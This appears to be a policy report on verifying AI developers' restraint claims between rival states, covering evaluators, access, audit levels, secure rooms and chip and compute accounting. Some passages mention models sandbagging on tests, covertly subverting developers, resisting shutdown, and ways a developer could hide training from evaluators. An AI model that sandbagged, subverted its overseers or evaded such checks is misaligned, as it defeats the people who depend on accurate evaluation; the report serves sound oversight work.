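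Rival companies have shown that a competitor can do some useful testing. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025 and relaxed some safeguards to do so, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic reported worrying behavior in two OpenAI models, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well in some tests of resistance to misuse. Each company published findings that the other might have preferred to keep private. But this is only weak evidence that Arden could admit someone from Boreal's side, because both companies are American, the models were already public, and neither exercise concerned a pause.

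An evaluator from a third country has less reason to favour either side. But it needs both governments to admit it, and its own country may also depend on them for trade or military protection. If either government stops cooperating, the evaluator may be unable to make it continue.

A mixed team can settle misunderstandings on the spot, but getting it admitted is as difficult as getting Country B's nominee admitted. It can also deadlock if every member must sign the report, because the two members from Country A could block any finding against Arden. If members may publish a dissent, officials in Country B at least learn what their own evaluators saw. The team could save time by agreeing on the facts, such as which jobs ran on which day, before arguing about what they mean.

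### METR, Apollo Research and similar nonprofits

The independent groups are probably the most technically skilled candidates. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI before leaving in 2022. This ties her to a developer, though she also told Time that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. METR has worked with the British government and the AI companies, and a Chinese official would probably regard it as Western rather than neutral.

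Apollo Research, an evaluator founded in London, studies whether models secretly work against the people who control them. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo also offers a commercial product called Watcher, so a rival government would want to know whether the developer it was evaluating was a customer.

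These groups currently study mostly how models behave. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce and Goodfire will examine the company's alignment tests and the inner workings of its models. None of these tasks involves confirming that training has stopped. The groups could learn to do that, but they would need people with different skills.

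Evaluators would also need more people. CNBC reported that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. When two of them and an outside researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones took this as a sign that the study was incomplete. Six months of job logs from a large developer could also be too much for a small team to analyze without AI, although software can match logs to a list of permitted jobs more reliably than it can interpret an agent's motives.

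### The American and British institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious American choice for a mirrored arrangement. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Commerce Department, and was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses that the companies then fixed.

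CAISI does well on financial independence because it does not need developers' fees to survive, but it would be hard for China to accept. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also issued the November restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. When CAISI took its present name in 2025, the department gave it the task of assessing adversaries' AI systems as well as American ones. Carvao, who supports early testing in principle, warned that such reviews are risky without legal limits and protection from political interference. Chinese officials would have even more reason than an American company to worry about interference.

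Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, might serve as a third-country evaluator, though it is also a government body. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the British as "honest brokers" between countries, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. China might not see Britain that way, because Britain is a military ally of the United States and shares intelligence with it.

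The institute's experience in 2026 showed how easily the United States could shut out even an ally. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without submitting it for the institute's usual early tests. This was the first time the company had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, though OpenAI had let the institute test Astra only days earlier. Later that month the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

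The Trump administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If the institute had been checking a six-month pause during the dispute, losing access for a few weeks could have left a gap in the evidence that later visits would not fully fill.

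### Singapore and the Chinese bodies

Singapore is a more plausible neutral host, because it has close relations with both the United States and China. In 2024 it designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. Government agencies fund the centre, so it is independent of American and Chinese developers but not of the Singaporean state. In 2025 Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. Hosting evaluations would be much harder than that, because Singapore would have to be willing to find that a large power and important trading partner had breached an agreement.

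China has no single institute equivalent to CAISI or the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. That makes it a natural contact for arranging an evaluation, but a member with the staff and equipment would have to carry it out.

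Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the members, has more of the technical skill. It researches AI safety and develops its own family of models, called Intern, and the Shanghai city government backs it. A Chinese developer might object to opening its records to a competitor, and an American one might object to both the competition and the state backing. The laboratory could more easily contribute specialists to a mixed team than act as the sole evaluator.

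Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that describes itself as independent of governments, works with Chinese companies and researchers on AI safety. In 2025 it published a framework for managing severe AI risks with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its private status may make it the easiest Chinese organization for Americans to talk to. But it has to operate under Chinese law and keep good relations with the people it advises, so an American government would ask how freely it could report a breach by a Chinese developer.

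Chinese regulators already review some AI products before release. Under measures adopted in 2023, providers of services able to influence public opinion must carry out security assessments and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Carvao notes that this system is closely tied to controls on information. The administration could order Boreal to cooperate with an evaluator, but its reviews of public chatbots do not give it practice in finding a hidden training run.

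### Rules on nationality and ownership

Even if both governments agree on an evaluator, the law may bar its staff from accessing the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

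The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government let selected American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* (Hindustan Times).

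The order lasted less than three weeks, but it could have stopped an evaluation immediately. British testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before its launch, and the order made no exception for them. A Chinese citizen working for an American nonprofit would also have lost access. US export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An evaluator might therefore need a licence for a foreign colleague as well as permission to enter the building.

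Anthropic has its own restriction, based on ownership and location. Its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that in September 2025 the company barred access to its models from regions such as China, and from companies anywhere whose majority owners are headquartered in those regions (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). A Chinese-owned evaluator could not avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule as Chhabra described it does not exclude a Chinese citizen employed by a British or American group. Anthropic could also make an exception to its own policy, but not to a government order.

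Evaluators sent to China would also have legal problems. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security and national interests. A foreign evaluator who copied Boreal's training records as part of the job might risk arrest unless the Chinese government had authorised the copying in writing.

How much these rules matter depends on the claim being checked. The June order restricted access to two models but did not mention records about them. An evaluator checking a pause may need only such records, while one checking a ceiling on capability has to use the models. For either kind of claim, the two governments could name the permitted evaluators in advance, issue any licences for the full period, and agree that if either government withdraws permission, the developer's claim counts as unchecked from that day.

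## The access evaluators need inside a developer

An evaluator that both governments have accepted still has to find out what Arden did, and the access it needs depends on the claim. A customer account may be enough to confirm that a model is not on sale, but checking a pause in training requires records that Arden would not normally share outside the company.

### From public queries to a desk in the office

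With the shallowest access, which any customer has, an evaluator sends prompts to Arden's public model and records the answers. This can show that a supposedly withheld model is available, or that a restricted function works for people who should not have it. It gives no information about models Arden has not released.

For those, the evaluator needs unreleased checkpoints. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4. Arden could still withhold a stronger checkpoint, and hashes solve part of this problem. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If Arden gives the evaluator the hashes of all its checkpoints on the first day of a pause, the evaluator can later confirm that a file it receives existed on that day. But the evaluator cannot use the hashes to detect a checkpoint that Arden left off the list.

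Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that block certain prompts and answers. A model that refuses to write a cyberattack may still be able to write one, so an evaluator measuring ability needs a version without safeguards. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. An evaluator may also want to fine-tune the model, because a little extra training sometimes brings out abilities that prompting does not.

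METR also received Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This text can show that a model recognised a test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If the text shows no sign of sandbagging, that is weaker evidence that the model didn't do it, since models do not write down everything that affects their answers.

An evaluator could have all this access to Arden's models and still not know whether Arden had trained another one. To find out, it needs training logs, which list each job, the computers used, the start and end times, and the checkpoints saved. Plans are useful too, because they show what Arden intended to train or release. Logs can also help explain a test score. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of the safety group Palisade Research has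 said that only this kind of access can establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown.

Internal-use records cover what Arden's employees and AI agents do with its models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information about how the companies used them. This is a useful precedent for competitors giving the same evaluator access, although all four companies are American.

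A developer's summary of internal use is much weaker evidence than the records. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey on model use gave little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's case also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. An evaluator checking a limit on automated research should therefore ask for the agents' logs rather than rely on employees' estimates of how much the agents did.

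Staff interviews can fill gaps in the records. An engineer may know that a job labelled "data cleaning" was really a training run. METR used interviews with key employees, as well as internal documents and written answers, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025. An interview is only private if no manager attends it or finds out afterwards who said what.

Evaluators have the deepest access when they are embedded in the company, with a desk and a company laptop. They may be able to attend meetings, read internal messages and talk to staff over lunch, which lets them learn about things they did not know to ask for. For example, if someone complains during a claimed pause that a new cluster is always full, the evaluators have a reason to request that cluster's logs.

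### Matching access to the claim

The table gives the least access that could test each kind of restraint claim if Arden's records are genuine.

| Claim | Least access | What the evaluator could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | Complete job lists and checkpoint dates for the period, with the right to open any job | A run on computers missing from the lists |
| Cap on training computation | The same records for the declared run and every run linked to it, including reinforcement learning, plus the model's size and amount of data | Computation that Arden recorded under another project |
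| Ceiling on capability | A full list of checkpoints, and queries, reasoning records and fine-tuning for the strongest ones without safeguards | An ability that the tests failed to bring out |
| Delayed or restricted release | Public queries and the list of approved users, plus the original release plan for a delay | Informal access for a partner company |
| Limit on AI-automated research | Agent logs, approval records and private interviews | Approvals that employees gave without reading the proposals |

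The records that are enough to verify a pause or a computation cap are still sensitive. A job list may reveal which experiments Arden repeated and which it abandoned, and this could save a competitor months.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit supports. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would all have more work if companies adopted the proposal. The levels are still useful here because they distinguish audits that can catch mistakes from those that can catch lies.

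An AAL-1, or limited assurance, audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of one system, can switch off the classifiers, and interviews some key employees. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, but takes most of the company's statements on trust and cannot detect an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

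AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor sees samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power, repeats some of the company's own tests, and interviews employees in several departments. The auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting of favourable results, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them and could miss a hidden training run.

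Random sampling is especially weak when a developer claims to have paused. Suppose Arden ran 10,000 jobs during the pause and five of them belonged to a forbidden run. An auditor who opens 200 jobs at random has about a 10% chance of finding any of the five. Opening the 200 largest jobs would work better, because a run big enough to matter would probably show up among them. Arden could still evade this check by splitting the run into smaller jobs.

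At AAL-3, or high assurance, a lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model and can examine any system or decision. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit at this level could detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the company's computing is properly accounted for. One of their sample findings is almost a restraint claim: "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". But they accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

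AAL-4, or very high assurance, would work even against a well-funded company trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would carry out unannounced inspections, use tamper-evident logs and hardware checks, and attack the verification system to find weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" confirmation and suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may require it. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. With large investments soon, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

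AAL-3 is not quite enough for sceptical readers like the officials in Country B, so the levels that auditors can already reach would do little to convince them that Arden had paused. But the levels measure confidence in a whole company's safety and security, and checking one narrow claim can take much less work. A few weeks of queries could give good evidence about a restricted release. To verify a pause in three named data centres, an evaluator might need AAL-3's depth in those buildings for six months, but not authority over everything else Arden does.

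### What Anthropic granted

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, Reuters reported in October. In the first tier, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the third tier also get access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights.

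METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its researchers can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

The accounts differ on what METR cannot see. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic may remove the same categories from METR's publications, so METR might still see some of them. The difference matters for a computation cap because the usual formula requires the number of parameters, which Anthropic might well regard as part of the architecture. Without it, METR could still estimate the computation from the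 hours that the chips were busy, but it would lose a way to cross-check the result.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that the team would have to read as many documents as an employee does while also designing its own tests. He is probably right about an audit of the whole company, but checking job logs against a promised pause is a much smaller task.

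### What OpenAI granted, and Altman's pledge

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. The announcement, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), offers assessors some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each group receives what OpenAI considers relevant to that group's task. Press coverage gives a team size and duration only for Apollo (six people, four months).

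Apollo will test four claims about subversion (a model's attempts to work covertly against its developers): that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not produce it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the reasoning and rewards where available. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

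The exception for intellectual property could seriously weaken a check on a pause, because almost any training log contains some. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A pause agreement could similarly treat a cluster as unchecked if the developer withholds its logs.

METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and it can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and records from the systems that monitor the model's behavior. This access could reveal a great deal about that run, but it does not give METR a list of OpenAI's other runs. ITPro reported that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for the company.

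Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers said the November terms fell far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

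OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, and Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as valuable work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow. But on the terms made public so far, OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge to give assessors access like an employee's. They can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee does not normally need permission to talk to a colleague. Apollo itself says that a truly independent assessment requires employee-level access, TecnoAndroid reported, and it calls the pilot a first step.

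### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The violations included work with an outside evaluator, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models monitorable, and a letter from the three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported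 that he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI disputed this on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety groups. OpenAI did not say what the three had shared or with whom, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if a researcher gave METR more than company policy allowed because he thought METR's investigation needed it.

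Whoever was right, an engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over his contact with METR has a reason to say less to the next evaluator. The three researchers warned that the dismissals had already discouraged open discussion. Suppose 30 of Arden's 200 training engineers know about a forbidden run, and an evaluator privately interviews 20 engineers chosen at random. If half of those who know would admit it when asked, the evaluator has about an 80% chance of hearing about the run. If fear reduces the share who would admit it to one in ten, the chance falls to about 26%. If Arden chooses the 20 engineers, it can pick only people who don't know about the run.

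Before the evaluation begins, Arden should therefore publish a rule on what employees may discuss and a promise not to punish them for discussing it. The evaluator should choose whom it interviews, and interview enough people that Arden cannot easily guess who revealed something. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But asking the company to confirm that it trained a model on a certain day might reveal which engineer had mentioned it. An evaluator with its own access to the logs could check that day's entries without asking anyone.

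### Protecting the models and the tests

Arden wants to keep its weights, methods and customers' data secret from the evaluator, which also has tests to hide from Arden. If Arden learns the questions in a hacking test, it can train a model to fail them so that the model appears to be below a capability ceiling. When checking a pause, the evaluator may only need to hide which cluster and dates it will check next. Some biological tests also contain information that nobody should publish.

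A secure room is the simplest form of protection. Arden puts the records on computers with no outside connection, and the evaluator reads them there and takes no copies. Companies already use similar "clean rooms" during mergers, when a buyer has to examine a competitor's secrets before the deal is complete. The room protects a model's weights better than its training methods. Nobody can memorise the 400 gigabytes that 200 billion parameters take up at two bytes each, but a useful training method may be short enough to remember. Arden also owns the computers in the room, so it can see which records the evaluator opens.

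With supervised queries, Arden keeps the model on its own systems, passes the evaluator's prompts to it and checks the answers for secrets. Developers can do this now at little cost, but Arden sees every question and could send the prompts to a weaker model. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's tests without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest adding distinctive text, called canary data, to the tests. If the evaluator finds that a later model can reproduce this text, the model was probably trained on the tests.

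Cryptographic methods rely less on promises. The evaluator can give Arden a hash of its tests in advance and reveal the tests afterwards, so Arden can confirm that nobody changed them to get a particular result. With a zero-knowledge proof, Arden could in principle prove that a model with a given hash produced certain answers without revealing the weights. Producing the proof generally takes far more computation than running the model, which makes the method impractical for the largest models. The method also can't verify anything about a model whose hash Arden never supplied.

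Protected hardware may be more practical. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that keeps a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner. Arden could load its model into an enclave, the evaluator could load its tests, and only the agreed results would come out. The enclave can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested this approach on Nvidia H100 chips, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only with small systems that were not in production. The approach also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese evaluator might not accept an attestation that depends on an American company's keys, and an American evaluator might likewise distrust one from a Chinese chip.

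For now, a secure room is probably the best choice for checking a pause, and supervised queries for testing a ceiling.

### Keeping the evaluator secure

An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see that model's output. In a description of these measures, METR (2026) warned staff that even confirming METR has no access to a model can reveal something by elimination.

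METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, attackers got into a researcher's personal cloud server because a fault in an app had silently switched off its login check. They stole a key for using public models and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice at first because it was used to heavy usage during evaluations.

In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR (2026) believes that attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public applications from its internal systems and added spending alerts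 where it could.

These attackers were apparently after money. A government that wanted Arden's methods could spend far more and try for longer, which is a good reason to keep Arden's records on Arden's premises. But strict secrecy also makes parallel evaluation harder, because if Evaluator A may discuss a model only with its own team, it cannot help Evaluator B work out why their results differ. The two would need permission in advance to compare specific records.

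### When the evaluator is foreign

Apart from the legal bars on foreign staff, the main extra risk is that Country B's government can pressure Evaluator B or its employees. When an honest specialist returns home after months inside Arden, intelligence officers may ask questions that are hard to refuse for someone with family and a career in Country B. A version of the model without safeguards is especially dangerous to share, because Evaluator B could use it to find real weaknesses in Country A's computers while appearing to run tests. Evaluator B could also collect enough of the model's answers to help Boreal train its own model. Arden would have to limit and record the queries, which would again reveal the tests to Arden.

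Interviews are riskier too. An Arden engineer who tells Evaluator B about a hidden run might fear a criminal investigation as well as dismissal, so Arden's promise of protection would not be enough. Country A would have to promise in writing not to prosecute anyone for answering questions within the agreed scope.

Giving the foreign evaluator less access to models and more to records could reduce these risks. To check a pause, Evaluator B could read job lists in a secure room, choose which jobs to open, and take away only its answers to an agreed set of yes-or-no questions. Twenty such answers contain at most 20 bits of information, far too little to smuggle out a model, but Evaluator B's staff could still remember what they read. To check a capability ceiling, Evaluator B could write the tests and watch Evaluator A run them on the version without safeguards. Evaluator B would then need proof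 that the tested model was Arden's strongest.

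## Evidence from chips and data centres

Suppose Arden promises not to do any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP for 180 days. Tests of its known models cannot show whether it is training another, so the evaluators also have to look at its computers. A finished model fits on a few disks, but training one at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips and usually several months, and the chips need buildings, electricity and a supplier. Evaluators can count Arden's chips to estimate its total computing capacity, subtract what was used for work they can confirm, and check whether enough is left for a forbidden run.

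Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions: whether Arden described its computing work accurately, whether that work kept to the rules, whether the chips in its known data centres did anything else, and whether Arden has chips that it didn't declare. A developer that wanted to cheat would do so where evaluators were least likely to detect it, so the overall probability of detection is roughly the lowest of the probabilities for the four questions.

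### Counting and locating the chips

Arden first lists every AI chip it owns or rents, with each chip's serial number, building and rack. Inspectors can check a random sample. If 5% of the listed chips were somewhere else, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Most existing work on this step comes from export control, where inspectors want to know whether a listed chip has gone missing. Evaluators checking a restraint claim worry more about chips that are present but not listed, which they cannot find by sampling the list. They also have to walk through the building, choose racks themselves and check whether each chip in them is on the list.

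In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate on-site inspections as established and highly effective, but invasive. They want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works, because a 2026 American indictment alleges that smugglers staged replica servers for an inspection. They rate video inspections, which cost less, as only moderately effective because a company could stage or fake the footage. They also suggest choosing chips at random and requiring the owner to ship them to an inspector within 24 to 48 hours. No government currently does this to enforce export controls.

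Between visits, evaluators can check a chip's location by timing its replies. Each advanced chip contains a secret cryptographic key, which lets it sign replies that no other chip could have produced. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of two milliseconds means the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip's owner can add delay, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains. The method can support Arden's statement that a chip is in a certain region, but it works only for chips that Arden has declared and connected to the network.

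Timing is a cheap way to check a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timing with four other kinds of location check. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them for *Should We Track AI Chips?* and reported that only timing and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them. They still recommended inspections for following up suspicious results.

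Location checks are also coming into commercial use. On 30 November Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to verify their chips' identity and location with its Fleet Intelligence software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. It sends data from the customer's servers to an Nvidia service and, on the two newest generations of chips, provides cryptographic proof that the parts are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or exactly how it will check location.

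A Chinese evaluator would have little reason to trust this system, since an American company runs it to help the US Commerce Department keep chips out of China. The evidence would be more convincing if Evaluator B ran its own timing servers near Arden's data centres and Evaluator A did the same near Boreal's. Both evaluators would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as with secure enclaves.

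### Checking the count against purchases and power

An inventory should match what chip designers, server builders and distributors have sold to the developer. Avellar and Grunewald think such paper trails are a weak check on their own, because companies can forge documents and chips often pass through several resellers. Smuggled chips don't appear in official records. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The CSET researcher she interviewed said nobody knows whether the undetected share of the trade is closer to 50% or 90%.

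Smuggling also complicates a restraint agreement. If Boreal held smuggled chips, an honest inventory would expose its suppliers to Country A, which would want to shut them down. Boreal would then have a reason to omit those chips even if it intended to keep its promise. Country A could offer not to use the inventory for export enforcement, but its officials might find that hard to accept.

Electricity use provides a rough check on the total. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts at full load. A building that regularly draws 200 megawatts contains something that Arden hasn't declared, although it may be ordinary computers. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes monitoring power,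 heat and network traffic from outside a data centre as a source of "some clues" about what happens inside. An evaluator can't tell from a monthly electricity bill whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

### How much computing a forbidden run needs

Suppose the evaluators have confirmed that Arden has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training rarely reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation (the share of the theoretical maximum that the chips achieve), the fleet performs

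100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore occupy the whole fleet for 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Arden has 432 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) over the 180-day period, and the run would need about 69 million of them, or about 16%. The run could use all the chips for about a month or about a sixth of them for the whole period.

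If the evaluators can confirm how Arden used 90% of its chip-hours, the remaining 10% is too little for the run at 40% utilisation. But if the 90% figure could be wrong by seven percentage points, as much as 17% may be unexplained, which would be enough for the run. Arden might also train more efficiently than the evaluators assumed.

| Chips | Utilisation | Time on the whole fleet | Share of 180 days |
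|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 29 days | 16% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 19 days | 11% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 12 days | 6.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 40% | 2.9 days | 1.6% |

No real training run reaches 100%, but using that figure avoids an argument between the two sides about how efficient Arden's engineers are. On that assumption, the evaluators have to confirm about 94% of the chip-hours after allowing for their own errors. They should also use the chips' speed in the fastest number format suitable for training, since many chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers.

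Mistakes in the inventory reduce the same margin. If Arden had 10,000 undeclared chips, they could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days at 40% utilisation. Completing the run would then take only about 6% of the declared chips' capacity, instead of 16%.

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because with a million chips, an error of less than 2% could hide a run of the same size. Developers' fleets keep growing and chips keep getting faster, so a fixed limit becomes harder to verify even if the evaluators work equally well. The parties can recover some of the margin for error by switching chips off. If Arden shut down half of its 100,000 chips and let inspectors seal them, the forbidden run would need 32% of the remaining chips. MIRI's draft treaty goes further and would require owners to power off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

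### Accounting for what the chips did

The next step is to confirm 94% of the chip-hours. An evaluator can start with Arden's job logs, but because Arden wrote them, the evaluator tests them by repeating some of the work. While a job runs, Arden records hashes of its code, data and intermediate results, so that Arden can't rewrite the records later. The evaluator then picks short stretches of the job at random. Arden loads the material for each stretch into a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected and disconnected from the internet. The cluster repeats the work and compares the results with the hashes. If they match, and the work needed as much computing as Arden claimed, the evaluator can count those chip-hours as confirmed.

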